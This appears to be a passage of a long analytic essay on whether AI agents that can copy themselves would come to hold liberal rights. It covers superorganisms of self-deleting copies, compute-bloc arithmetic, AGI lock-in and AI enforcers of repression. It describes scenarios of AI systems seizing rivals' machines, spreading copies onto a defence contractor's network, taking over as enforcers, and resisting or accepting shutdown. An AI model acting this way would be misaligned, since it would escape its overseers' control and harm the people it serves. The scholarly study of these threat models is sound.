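Oil states are a similar problem for Morris. Qatar uses more energy per person than almost any other country but has an absolute ruler. Morris could borrow Ross's point that oil makes a country rich without changing how most people work, but this shifts the explanation from energy back to how much rulers need their people. In a reply published with the book, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished the values people hold from those they ought to hold, and Morris's evidence concerns only the values people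 hold.

The two theories are hard to apply to AI agents and may lead to opposite predictions. Hanson's ems are individually poor, but their society uses far more energy than ours, and an em running at a thousand times human speed would use a lot of energy just to think. Hanson also says that ems need not suffer hunger, illness or unexpected death, so their poverty would differ from a peasant's. If farmers became strict because a bad harvest could kill them, poor ems might not have that reason to be strict.

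## Groups of copies and the loss of individual equality

Most of Hanson's ems compete as individuals, and each has to pay for its own hardware. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that groups of related copies, whose members are willing to be deleted if it serves the group's aims, could drive such individuals out of the market. He called these groups superorganisms, a word biologists use for ant colonies. He made the same case about intelligent software in general in the talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), so the argument does not depend on brain scanning becoming possible.

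### Why competition would favour superorganisms

Human workers spend much of the day tired, bored or distracted. A superorganism could save a copy of a member at its most alert, start that copy whenever a short job came in, and delete it when the job was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for jobs that take less than an hour. A superorganism's members would cooperate with this, whereas an em that cared about its own survival would try to escape.

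A superorganism could also learn faster. It could teach a trade to thousands of copies in different ways, keep the ones that did best and delete the rest. It could test a saved copy's loyalty exhaustively, fill any number of posts with that copy, and replace each one before experience changed its values. And it could profit from its improvements without help from the courts, because its members would limit their own copying for the good of the group. An improved worker who copied herself without limit would soon push her wage down to subsistence, and whoever had paid for the improvement would lose money.

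Where wages are close to the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would be enough to drive out independent agents. Suppose an independent agent and a member of a superorganism rent identical machines, and the member does a fifth more work. The superorganism gains by renting more machines as long as each member earns more than the rent, and its expansion raises rents and lowers wages. Once its members only break even, the independent agent earns five-sixths of the rent it must pay to keep running.

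A government could ban superorganisms, but Shulman expects competition between countries to undermine the ban. If economies double every few weeks, a country that allowed superorganisms would soon be far richer than one that did not. It might also be more willing to fight. He imagines two powers that could each destroy the other in a first strike, but the attacker would lose 90 percent of its population to retaliation. Ordinary people would regard that loss as a catastrophe, while a superorganism could treat it as the routine deletion of copies on a larger scale and run new ones once it had rebuilt its hardware.

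### Whether copies would accept deletion

Shulman points out that some people already hold views that would make deletion acceptable. In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought he dies. Someone who believes the traveller dies might still accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts death, especially if other copies will carry on the work.

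In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five openly available models on short dialogues that defined what "I" refers to, such as the model's file of numbers, its goal, or one running process. The dialogues expressed no preferences about survival. Hao and Ho then described a plan to shut the model down, delete its file and give its work to an identical system elsewhere. Models without this training approved 47 percent of the time, and 58 percent of the time when the replacement was an unrelated model. Fewer than 1 percent of their answers called the identical system "me".

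Training on definitions that allow several selves raised approval of the identical replacement to between 74 and 95 percent. Training a model to identify with a single running process made it 52 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to end that process and start another. The scenarios were written ones in which the model lost nothing by agreeing, so the results may not predict what an agent would do if it could prevent its own deletion. But they suggest that a developer could use a modest amount of training to make copies much more willing to accept replacement, without waiting for competition to select willing ones.

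### Rights inside a superorganism

Liberal rights protect people who want something that a ruler or neighbour would take from them. A member that wants only what its group wants has little use for such protection. It needs no property of its own, and a vote would add little because identical members would vote alike. The group might protect some disagreement about methods, since it gains when members report mistakes, but it would have no reason to protect disagreement about aims. Replacing a suspect with a new copy would also take it fewer resources than holding a trial.

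Rights would matter to a member that changed its mind. Suppose a group starts a copy on Monday to negotiate with a supplier and plans to delete it on Friday. The copy agrees on Monday, but by Friday it has come to like the supplier, wants to see how the deal turns out, and asks to continue. A right to life would protect the copy, but the group's advantage over its competitors depends on deleting it anyway.

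The group could answer that the copy had consented. Liberal law already limits that defence, because courts will not enforce a contract in which a person sells himself into slavery. Consent is an even weaker defence if the group trained the copy to give it.

### Making allies by copying

Agents outside a superorganism might still have rights against it, if it gained by respecting those rights. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on niceness and liberalism, describes liberalism as a way for agents with different values to live together by respecting boundaries. He imagines kind, law-abiding people who spend all their money making paperclips. Their neighbours may think this is a waste, but a liberal would leave them alone. Carlsmith would extend the same tolerance to peaceful AI systems with strange goals, mainly for ethical reasons.

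He also sees practical benefits, since free societies attract talented people and secure boundaries save resources that would otherwise go into conflict. These benefits often come from cooperation between agents with "broadly comparable levels of power", which AI could end. Carlsmith doubts that the benefits would disappear altogether, because humans and AI systems may pass through important stages in which neither dominates.

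Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that copying could weaken the practical case. A person who wants allies has to cooperate with others, charm them or share the gains. An AI system could do the same, but it could also make more copies of itself, and it might break into its rivals' computers to run copies there. Byrnes was unsure what would happen, but thought copying might remove the strategic advantage of getting along with others.

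His argument is troubling because many of the rights in the historical cases began as offers to people whom rulers could not manufacture, such as rowers, recruits and voters. But copies need hardware, so an AI whose 1,000 machines are all busy gains nothing by starting another copy. An ally who brings 500 more machines makes it 50% stronger. Copying therefore replaces allies who offer only skill or loyalty, but not allies who own compute, unless the AI can seize their machines.

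### Kinship between copies

Humans also cooperate because evolution and culture have made many of them care about others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks examines whether the same could happen to AI, focusing mainly on how AI systems would treat humans. He argues that several of the mechanisms behind human altruism would fail to protect us or would make things worse. Reciprocity, for example, benefits an agent only when the other side has something to offer, so AI systems could reciprocate with one another while ignoring humans. A very powerful AI agent may likewise see little point in reciprocating with a weak one.

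Kin selection, the evolution of altruism towards relatives, works even without repayment. In biology, a gene for helping a relative tends to spread if

r × b > c,

where b is the benefit to the relative, c is the cost to the helper, and r is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have an r of one half, so helping a sibling pays if the benefit is more than twice the cost. An exact copy has an r of 1, so helping it pays whenever the benefit exceeds the cost at all. This is the logic behind Shulman's superorganisms, and it gives copies no reason to help anyone else. Hendrycks adds that competition between groups encourages kindness within a group and viciousness towards outsiders, as chimpanzees show in their treatment of neighbouring troops.

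Hendrycks has more hope for institutions in which cooperating AI systems band together against any that try to dominate, as the foragers Boehm described did. He notes that this works only while no single agent is stronger than all the others combined, and that power often becomes highly concentrated.

### Intelligence that money can buy

While Hobbes stressed that human bodies are equally easy to kill, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard emphasizes how similar human minds are. In an undated abstract, *The Ethics of Artificial and Augmented Intelligence*, he attributes humanity's gradual movement towards social equality to the fairly even distribution of mental ability. People can know only about 200 others well, but an artificial mind might know millions and understand how they interact, which would give it extraordinary power over politics.

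In *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence* (2011), Hibbard explains how the gap in intelligence could grow. If intelligence depends on how large a brain someone can afford, and wealth depends on intelligence, then wealth and intelligence increase each other. Eventually the most intelligent would speak languages that others could never learn, and most people would lose any part in social decisions.

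Hibbard was writing about humans and the machines that serve them, but the feedback could also operate among AI agents. Whether it widens the relative gap between them depends on how much agents earn from extra compute. Suppose two agents spend all their income on compute, and one starts with twice as much compute as the other. If it also earns twice as much, it will always have twice as much compute. The relative gap widens only if the larger agent earns more than twice as much, perhaps because it can solve problems that no number of smaller agents could solve together.

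### The arithmetic of parity

Early in the First World War the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how numbers and quality combine in a fight. Suppose A fighters of quality p face B fighters of quality q, where quality is the rate at which one fighter disables enemies. If everyone can shoot at everyone, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting and how good they are:

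dA/dt = −qB and dB/dt = −pA.

The quantity pA² − qB² therefore stays constant throughout the fight, so the side with the larger product of quality and squared numbers wins. As with Bingham's stone-throwers, a larger side both does more damage and spreads out the damage it takes, which is why numbers are squared.

Under Lanchester's square law, a group's fighting strength is the skill of each member times the square of their number. Two ordinary fighters have a strength of 1 × 2² = 4, the same as one fighter who is four times as good. Three have a strength of 9, so they would beat him with about 2.2 fighters (√5) left. People rarely differ in skill by much more than a factor of four, and nobody can buy himself extra bodies, so humans are roughly equal.

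AI agents can buy numbers. If a bloc has compute C and each copy needs an amount c, it can run C/c copies, and its strength is

q × (C/c)².

At least in this kind of fight, an agent that uses four times as much compute as another must therefore be more than sixteen times as good to be worth running in place of four smaller ones. If every bloc can use the best design, no bloc has an advantage in quality, and only the amount of compute matters.

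| Shares of compute (percent) | Strength of the largest bloc | Strength of the other two together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 35, 25 | 1,600 | 3,600 | The other two can stop the largest |
| 60, 25, 15 | 3,600 | 1,600 | The largest can defeat both at once |

In the 40–35–25 case, any two blocs outweigh the third, so each has a reason to stay on reasonable terms with the others. In the 60–25–15 case, the largest bloc would still have about 45 of its 60 units after defeating both rivals. To restrain it, the other two would need agents at least 2.25 times as good as its own.

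Smaller blocs with enough compute between them to stop the largest can still lose if they act too late. Suppose a bloc with 40 units of compute attacks one with 25 while a third, with 35, stands by. The attacker wins with about 31 units left, too few to beat the third bloc. But if it captures 4 of the defeated bloc's units intact and runs its own copies on them, it has slightly more than 35. Byrnes's comparison with zombies illustrates this danger.

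The middle bloc would also be wrong to help the largest divide up the weakest. If the two split the weakest bloc's 25 units evenly and lost nothing in the fight, they would have 52.5 and 47.5 units, and the largest could then defeat the middle one.

A third bloc also changes Shulman's example of a war with 90 percent losses. If an attacker with 40 units destroyed a rival but lost 90 percent of its own machines, it would have 4 units left, and an untouched third bloc with 25 could defeat it. Even if a superorganism does not mind losing its members, it has reason to fear losing its machines while other blocs keep theirs.

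### Rights between blocs

An independent agent with 0.1 percent of all compute would be 160,000 times weaker than a bloc with 40 percent. Matching the bloc would take 400 such agents acting together. Blocs could therefore be equal in power to one another while individual agents were far weaker.

The resulting rights would resemble the sovereignty of states more than the rights of citizens. States recognize one another's borders and sign treaties, but a balance of power between them does little for the people inside. Louis XIV's neighbours joined forces against him in the Nine Years' War and made him give up some of his conquests, but this gave his soldiers no say in government. A balance doesn't always protect small states either. Between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up all of Poland, partly so that none of them would gain too much more than the others.

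Blocs might keep their treaties better than kings did. Shulman suggests inspection teams of copies from each bloc. Any member could raise the alarm alone, messages home would be short and public, and the inspectors would regularly return to an earlier saved state, so they could not carry secrets away. Byrnes doubts that AI systems could easily trust each other even if they could read each other's code, because a system would have to prove that the code it shows is the code it runs. Another reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested that two AI systems could together build a third to carry out their agreement, and gradually hand over their resources to it.

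Human law might also give rights to groups because copies are hard to count. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an AI assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. With help from other companies' agents, they end up using a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and it is unclear whether the assistant and its copies were one agent or eighteen.

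Arbel and colleagues propose "algorithmic corporations", which humans would own but AI agents would run. These could hold property, including compute, and make contracts. Their AI managers would share control only with agents whose goals matched theirs, since after a mistake they could lose the compute they need. Corporations that chose badly would run out of money, and those that survived would tend to act as single agents with consistent goals. The proposal is meant to make AI agents accountable for harm, not to protect them, but it would give property and contract rights to whichever group held the compute. A subordinate agent would have only the powers its managers gave it.

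Competition between blocs could give some protection to agents that belong to none of them. If an agent could move its file to a rival bloc, each bloc would have a reason to offer it decent terms, just as English lords had a reason to offer peasants decent terms after the Black Death. But a bloc needs to attract a skilled agent only once, because the bloc can then run as many copies of that agent as it likes.

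### Copies that drift apart

In his reply to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that superorganisms would grow very large. Copies that adapt to different jobs become different, and what they have learned may be hard to merge. A group could prevent this by constantly replacing all its members with fresh copies of one em, but it would innovate much less, and a copy that is good on average across all jobs may be worse at each one than a specialist. Hanson adds that in both evolution and human organizations, loyalty and shared values are strong on small scales, such as a team or a firm, and weak on larger ones, such as a nation.

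Identical goals can also set copies against each other. If an agent wants to earn money for itself, its copy wants money for the copy, and the two will compete for the same client. Copies cooperate more naturally when they share a goal that does not refer to themselves, such as winning a particular lawsuit. Arbel and colleagues note that an agent's goals depend on its instructions and memories as well as its training. Copies with different employers may therefore soon want different things. Even copies that agree completely can coordinate badly, as when two lifeboats go to the same swimmer while another drowns.

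If large blocs split into factions, the balance between them could become more stable. Suppose the bloc with 60 percent divides into three equal parts, making the shares 20, 20, 20, 25 and 15 percent. No bloc could then dominate the rest, but an agent with a tenth of a percent would still be far too weak to resist any of them. Individuals would become roughly equal again only if the blocs split much further.

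Hanson's objection supports individual rights more strongly where it concerns property. He argues that ems could get most of the gains Shulman describes through property rights, contracts and trade. For example, before making a copy, an em could agree to what resources the copy would start with and that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for itself. Ems would need property rights anyway, to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them. Extending an existing system of rights to copies of the same em would probably cost less than keeping their values identical. Such a system depends on someone enforcing its rules against blocs strong enough to ignore them.

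### When defence is easier than attack

Lanchester's law treats attackers and defenders alike, but defenders often have an advantage. If they fight d times as effectively, an attacker needs more than √d times their compute to win. If d is 4, the bloc with 60 percent of the compute could no longer defeat the other two together, because their strength would be 4 × 40² = 6,400 against its 60² = 3,600. It could still defeat either one alone, so the smaller blocs would be safe only as long as they defended each other.

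An agent with 0.1 percent of all compute would need defence to be 160,000 times as effective as attack to hold out alone against a bloc with 40 percent. Encryption can give defenders an advantage that large, since encrypting a file takes a fraction of a second and breaking good encryption may be practically impossible. It could protect an agent's files and messages, but not the machine the agent runs on, which someone can seize or switch off. Backups on many hidden machines would make the agent safer, and Hendrycks acknowledges that it may be hard to find effective ways to destroy such a system.

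Large blocs of identical copies may be vulnerable to attack because they all share the same software flaws. An attacker who found a flaw could disable millions of copies almost as easily as a single copy. Lanchester's law would then be a poor guide, because extra copies would add little protection. A bloc could reduce the danger by making its members different, but the more they differed, the harder it would be to keep their goals the same.

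## Rule enforced by AI: permanent control or a liberal order

A bloc or government that became stronger than all its rivals together would face no outside check. Human rulers with great power have always lost it eventually, often because they died or their soldiers deserted them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could remove these weaknesses, but Goldstein and Salib expect markets and democracy to survive advanced AI. The forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about what a completely dominant ruler could do and the second is about whether a liberal society would let such a ruler arise.

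### How AI could make rule permanent

Finnveden and colleagues assume that AI systems can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that an institution that already has "uncontested military and economic dominance" and uses such systems for all its essential work could keep power for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, but they do not claim that this is likely.

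Regimes have fallen because of foreign enemies, ageing leaders, new technologies and rebellions. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and AI systems need not age. New inventions would be unlikely to help a rival catch up with a ruler who was already far ahead. Rebellions often succeed because soldiers or officials change sides, which loyal AI systems would not do.

The AI systems would have to stay loyal while learning about a changing world, and learning might alter their goals. Like one of Shulman's superorganisms, the institution could start a fresh copy of a trusted system for each difficult decision. It could give several copies the same facts in different orders and distrust any judgement that depended on the order. If it still feared that the systems' goals would change, it could halt philosophical and even technological progress.

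Watching the population would be affordable. In 2022, renting chips that may match the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so having one AI watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. Computing prices have fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade, and another such decade would cut the yearly cost to between $290 and $14,600. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance might be enough, since the institution mainly has to stop people from building very destructive weapons, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

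Loyalty is the least certain step, because nobody can yet reliably give an AI system the goals they intend. A dominant institution could take its time testing, but a government still competing for dominance might not. Finnveden and colleagues expect that disloyal systems would end up ruling the world.

### The case that liberal institutions would survive

Goldstein and Salib reply that no institution has ever been dominant in this sense, and that elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist to prevent such dominance. They see no clear reason why the many groups in a liberal society would agree to create a dominant institution.

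More broadly, they ask whether each of the standard arguments for markets and democracy would survive AI, enormous economic growth and the settlement of space. They expect markets to work better as AI makes it cheaper to check quality and negotiate contracts. Pooling voters' judgements, one advantage of democracy, would matter less if individuals could make very accurate predictions. But people would still need a way to compromise with those who hold different values, and a way to remove bad rulers without bloodshed, especially if dictators could live for centuries.

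Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who expected industrial capitalism to end in crisis. Instead, wages rose and voters created welfare states. But elites may have made these concessions because they needed workers, who could strike and riot, and the same institutions might not adapt once that pressure ends. Constitutional limits also depend on officials who refuse illegal orders. Replacing them with AI would remove this protection unless developers trained the AI to refuse too.

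### The revolt model with AI enforcers

Acemoglu and Robinson's model shows how much could change. In the earlier example, the elite has 60 units a year and the poor 40. A revolt would leave the poor with 50, and the vote would leave the elite with 45. If a threat of revolt appears in half of all years, the elite has to choose between repression and the vote. Its income from repression is

60 × (1 − 0.55κ),

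where κ is the share of a year's income that repression destroys. The factor of 0.55 reflects the fact that the elite represses only in years of threat. With human soldiers, κ was 0.5 and the elite extended the vote. If κ falls below about 0.45, it prefers repression.

| Who enforces the elite's rule | κ | Elite's income with repression | Elite's choice (the vote gives it 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human soldiers | 0.5 | 43.5 | The vote |
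| Loyal AI systems | 0.1 | 56.7 | Repression |
| AI systems that demand 12 units a year | 0.1 | 44.7 | The vote |
| Loyal AI systems, against citizens with strong new weapons | 0.6 | 40.2 | The vote |

With loyal AI enforcers and a κ of 0.1, the elite would repress rather than pay welfare even if a threat appeared every year, because it would keep 54 units instead of 50.

AI enforcers could also deter revolt by making it less likely to succeed. In the model, the poor always win. Suppose instead that they might lose, and would get nothing if they did. Revolt is then worthwhile only if their chance of winning is above 80 percent, because they already have 40 units and victory would leave them with 50. If AI enforcers cut that chance to 75 percent, the poor would not revolt, and the elite would keep all 60 of their units without promising anything or using force.

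The same numbers apply to a country where everyone already has the vote. An elite that relied on human soldiers would lose 1.5 units a year by abolishing the vote, while one with loyal AI enforcers would gain 11.7, minus whatever the coup destroyed. Citizens would then have to rely on the values of the people who commanded the AI systems, or on safeguards built into the systems.

### When citizens have new weapons

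Technology might also make citizens more dangerous to their rulers. Goldstein and Salib cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, that progress may make powerful weapons cheap enough for ordinary people to obtain. If such weapons raised κ to 0.6, the elite would again do better by granting the vote, as in the last row of the table.

A weapon that only destroys things gives citizens less leverage than one that lets them win. In the model, the poor gain nothing from a revolt that ruins 70 percent of the economy. Tools that disabled a ruler's drones but left the factories standing would help them more. If a handful of people could use a weapon without help, they would hold the leverage, and they might not want votes for everyone.

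Dangerous weapons could also give the state a reason to watch everyone. Finnveden and colleagues point out that any civilization might need extensive surveillance to survive such weapons. A liberal government might build a surveillance system to stop terrorists, and a later ruler could use it against protesters.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that liberty exists in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to protect rights and society is strong enough to restrain the state. They argue that AI could push a country out of the corridor by giving the state too much control, or by giving private groups enough power to overwhelm the state. New weapons would therefore support liberal rights only if they made repression difficult without making government impossible.

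### Enforcers with goals of their own

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a ruler could count on AI enforcers, which might have their own goals and, if poor, might want a share of tax revenue. In the example, enforcers that demanded 12 units a year would take more than the elite gained by repression, so the elite would prefer the vote.

But the elite could take the 12 units from the poor, who have 40 and cannot resist. If the enforcers were strong enough to make demands, they might take over. The Mamluks, enslaved soldiers who served the sultans of Egypt, seized power in 1250 and ruled until 1517, but ordinary Egyptians gained no say in government.

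AI enforcers might win rights for themselves. They would face the same commitment problem as the poor, since a ruler could promise them compute during a revolt and retrain them afterward. To make the promise believable, the ruler might have to give them control of their own files and machines, or a formal say in decisions. But a ruler with one obedient system could replace the rest with copies of it. Disloyal enforcers would therefore limit a ruler only if developers could not make loyal ones, and even then they might protect only themselves.

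### Holding territory without consent

Armies have to hold ground as well as win battles, and some people argue that holding ground will always require popular consent. American forces defeated Iraq's army within weeks in 2003 but then spent years fighting insurgents. Local people can sabotage mines and railways, and large protests can force a government to occupy its own cities. On this view, a ruler has to win people over unless he is willing to kill or expel them. Democracies have an advantage because opponents of the government can take power by winning an election instead of a civil war.

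Others reply that rulers have needed consent mainly because their economies needed willing workers. If robots ran the mines, power stations and chip factories, a ruler would only have to guard those places. Robots might also carry out killings and expulsions that human soldiers would refuse.

Which side is right may depend on how spread out the economy is. After 2003, insurgents sabotaged Iraq's northern export pipeline so often that it carried little oil for several years, but the country kept exporting through its southern terminals. Sabotage would do more damage to an automated economy that relied on thousands of miles of cable and track than to one concentrated in a few fortified sites. The war in Ukraine is weak evidence about robots acting alone, because infantry and drones fight together there and people build and repair the drones.

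AI agents would have even less protection from an occupier than humans do. A bloc that captures a data centre doesn't need the consent of the agents running there, since it can delete them and run copies of its own agents. The original agents' best defence might be a believable threat to destroy the machines before the attacker can capture them.

### Keeping the peace without votes

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the vote makes a promise credible. AI agents may have other ways to make promises credible. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values could design AI systems that pursue an agreed compromise and give those systems the military power to enforce it.

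Two warring blocs could likewise build a third system and gradually hand over their resources to it, as a reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested. If each has 50 units of compute and they transfer one unit at a time, a bloc that cheats gets ahead by at most one unit. Both could inspect the system's code and training and run their own tests, but it would be hard to verify that it had the goal they intended and that neither bloc had hidden a flaw in it.

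The blocs could also merge by building a single successor that pursues both their goals. The rule for combining the goals matters a great deal. Suppose they have 100 units to divide, each bloc cares only about how many units serve its goal, and the successor gives the first bloc's goal a weight of 0.6 and the second's 0.4. If it maximizes the weighted sum, it will spend all 100 units on the first goal, because every unit adds more value there. If x is the number of units for the first goal, maximizing

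x^0.6 × (100 − x)^0.4

gives the first goal 60 units and the second 40. The blocs could also simply write fixed shares into the agreement.

Neither method protects agents too weak to take part in the bargain. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where no African ruler had a seat, European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory, which reduced the risk of war between them.

Bullock and colleagues expect AI to make binding agreements easier for ordinary people too, though they warn that similar tools could help plotters organize a coup. Goldstein and Salib doubt that people would want agreements enforced so strongly, since contracts, laws and elections already offer commitments of different strengths and lengths. Their objection works for people who can rely on courts, but not for blocs stronger than any court.

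Deals that nobody can change would also preserve mistakes. Elections let people reverse a bad policy, and losing parties accept defeat partly because they may win next time. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all changes except a few kinds that it endorses, such as the results of democratic votes. But its designers would still have to decide which agents could vote.

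### Votes for agents that can be copied

Markets can work fairly well even when AI agents can be copied, according to Goldstein and Salib, because they already work when some people control far more economic activity than others. One trader using algorithms can direct millions of transactions a day. But elections that give each person one vote would break down if agents could multiply at will. Suppose a country has 50 million voters, and each AI voter costs £1 an hour to run and needs to exist only for the hour of the vote. Anyone with slightly more than £50 million could then outvote the whole country.

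The vote would also stop working as a commitment, because an elite that could buy a majority could promise the poor control over taxes and then set the taxes itself. Leaders would need support only from the few people or agents that could afford the most copies, so they would have less reason to provide public services.

Goldstein and Salib suggest several remedies. The law could deny a vote to an AI agent that does what a particular person wants, since that vote would only duplicate the person's own. Agents with goals of their own could have a limited share of the total vote. The law could also limit copying, or require new agents to vary randomly in their political views or to hold basic liberal values. A constitution could prevent ordinary majorities from changing these rules. Goldstein and Salib argue that all parties should prefer such rules if buying votes is expensive, the outcome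 is uncertain, and the contest could destroy democracy's benefits for everyone.

A cap on the AI vote would protect humans better than it would protect AI agents from one another. If humans had 80 percent of the votes and agents had 20 percent, a bloc that controlled all the agents' votes would need only about 38 percent of human voters to win. Among the agents, the largest group of copies would still win every vote. In a population made up only of AI agents, the cap would have no effect.

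Limits on copying address the problem more directly, but officials would have to find hidden copies and decide which agents count as separate voters. Countries might also compete by allowing more copies.

Random variation would make copying a poor way to gain votes, as long as the law set the odds fairly. If a million new agents each had an even chance of supporting either party, the gap between the two sides would typically be about 1,000 votes, and the creator could not know in advance which side would benefit. But if each agent had a 55 percent chance of sharing its creator's views, the creator would gain about 100,000 net votes. The remedy depends on who sets the odds and whether anyone can check them. It would also weaken blocs that rely on their members having identical goals, so those blocs would have good reason to evade it. All these rules would be easier to agree on before anyone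 knew which bloc would have the most compute.

### Whether liberal societies would still perform better

Liberal institutions may also have spread because countries that adopted them did better than their rivals. Bullock and colleagues argue that free societies have generally been more prosperous, innovative and resilient than others. Foreign competition has sometimes pushed rulers to reform. Russia freed its serfs in 1861, five years after losing the Crimean War, and Japan began to dismantle its feudal order after American warships forced it to open its ports. If this explanation is right, a ruler might grant rights even if his own people posed no threat to him.

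The evidence supports markets and personal freedom better than it supports elections. China grew very quickly after 1978 by freeing parts of its economy, but the Communist Party kept its monopoly on power. The effects of democracy are also hard to separate from those of wealth, because democracies are more likely to last in rich countries.

Central planning by AI might remove part of the liberal advantage, as von Knebel expects. Goldstein and Salib reply that computers can process information but cannot easily get it from people. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, they argue that much of what people know is tacit, meaning they cannot put it into words. A tenant may not know how much a quieter flat is worth to her until she has to choose between two rents. Some of this information may not exist until people make such choices. Goldstein and Salib add that a planner could not improve on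 a competitive market that has no failures, because such a market leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

That last argument does little to explain why rights would keep spreading. Even a planner that only matched the market would remove the competitive pressure on rulers to adopt liberal institutions. Governments compete in military power as well as in citizens' welfare, and a planned economy that spent little on its people might build more weapons.

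The argument about tacit knowledge is weaker for AI agents than for people. A planner that held an agent's file could start a thousand copies, offer each a different price, record their choices and then delete the copies. It could not do this to agents that controlled their own files, so the market would keep more of its advantage over planning where agents already had property rights over themselves.

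Innovation may be harder to plan. Stalin's government forced imprisoned engineers to design aircraft, among them Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme. A ruler could similarly let AI researchers argue freely inside a closed laboratory. But the Soviet economy fell behind, partly because people outside the state could not start a business around an idea that planners had rejected. An AI planner could fund many competing ideas at once, but it would have to recognize good ones and accept results that threatened its own plans.

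Better performance also protects rights only when rulers have rivals. The dominant institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe could stop all technological progress without falling behind anyone.

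## What groups of language-model agents have done

Researchers have begun to put AI agents into small artificial societies. The agents run on language models, which are trained on large amounts of human writing. In some societies the agents share a fishery or elect leaders, and in one they can rob each other. These experiments can test the material explanation of rights only if the agents have something to withhold, are of similar strength, or are hard to coerce. For a good test, researchers must also change one of those conditions and see whether the agents treat each other differently.

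### Leaders who can replace their followers

The closest test so far, *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026), concerns the leverage that comes from being able to leave. It had 30 agents play a game about joining groups, all running on GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of two OpenAI models in the study. An agent on its own loses 1 unit a round. Members of a group split that loss equally, but followers also lose 0.6 units a round by giving up control of their affairs, so a follower is better off than a lone agent only in a group of three or more. A leader can take 0.4 units a round from any follower, and an exploited follower has to leave when the five-round term ends.

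When a follower leaves, fewer members remain to share the cost, so the leader's share rises. In a group of seven, it rises from a seventh to a sixth of a unit in every later round. The game has a 99 percent chance of continuing after each round, so a leader who drives a follower away can expect to lose about 2.26 units, more than the 1.96 gained by exploiting one follower for a term. In a group of eight, the expected loss is 1.70 units, so exploiting a follower is profitable. The theory therefore predicts that the threat of leaving can protect followers only in groups of up to seven.

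That calculation assumes that nobody takes the follower's place. In the simulations, leaders could attract new followers, and agents who had left often got a chance to return. At least two groups of three to seven members coexisted in 117 of the 200 terms, but they kept breaking up and re-forming. Some groups grew to 14 members.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations, five that began with one leader in charge of everyone and five that began with all agents independent. After the first term, leaders exploited followers 52.9 percent of the time in the first set and 42.2 percent in the second. Leaders took 104.4 percent of the gains from sharing costs in the first set, which left followers worse off than if they had stayed alone, and 91.9 percent in the second. Spreading out authority at the start may have helped followers a little, though ten runs are too few to be sure.

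The researchers also presented GPT-6 Sol, the larger model, with 1,988 decisions that Luna leaders had faced. Sol began new exploitation in 41.8 percent of them and Luna in 31.8 percent. In the cases where only Sol chose to exploit, Luna mostly wrote about the higher costs after followers left, while Sol mostly wrote about the replacements who would soon arrive. Caribbean planters could also count on replacements while the slave trade continued. A model's explanation may not reveal the real cause of its choice, but Sol's choices fit the idea that replaceable followers have little leverage.

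Followers in this game could withhold their share of the costs, but they could not fight back, and taking from them required no guards or effort. The researchers varied who had authority at the start, but not how easily a leader could replace a follower.

### Laws, votes and exile

Other experiments let agents make their own rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery that collapses if they take too much. They propose laws and vote on them, and software checks each proposal and puts it into effect. A law can penalize large catches, move resources between agents or exile an agent. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the survival of the whole group by 22.5 percentage points. When the fishery could not feed all five, the advantage disappeared.

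Each agent had some leverage because it could harm the others by overfishing. But the software enforced the laws, so the majority could coerce an agent with almost no effort. The researchers varied the food supply, which bears on Hanson's claim that liberal values depend more on wealth than on any of the three conditions. Survival is a poor measure of liberty, since a group can keep everyone alive under harsh laws.

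*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) extends the simulation that the fishery study built on. Candidates with different personalities draft policies for managing a shared resource, and the other agents elect one by plurality. The voters have leverage because a candidate needs their support to lead. But the researchers built the elections into the simulation, so the experiment cannot show whether agents would choose to give each other a vote.

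In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) gave agents much more freedom. They ran five versions of a simulated town for 15 days of real time. Agents with roles such as engineer or conflict mediator moved between more than 40 places, had to keep up their resources, and could befriend, threaten or punch each other. At the town hall they could propose rules, including ones that redistributed credits or permanently deleted an agent, and a proposal took effect if it won 70 percent of the vote. A minority of more than 30 percent could therefore block a law against itself, but a smaller one needed help from others.

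The five towns had the same rules and roles and differed only in their models. Four used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture. The towns visibly diverged within a week, and the results ranged from stable government by discussion to the collapse of the whole population. Agents on the same model also behaved differently in the mixed town than in the town that used only that model.

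The five towns shared the same material conditions, so those conditions cannot explain why some fared so much better than others. The difference must have come from the models or from chance, and with one run of each town it is hard to tell how much was chance.

### Complaints about work

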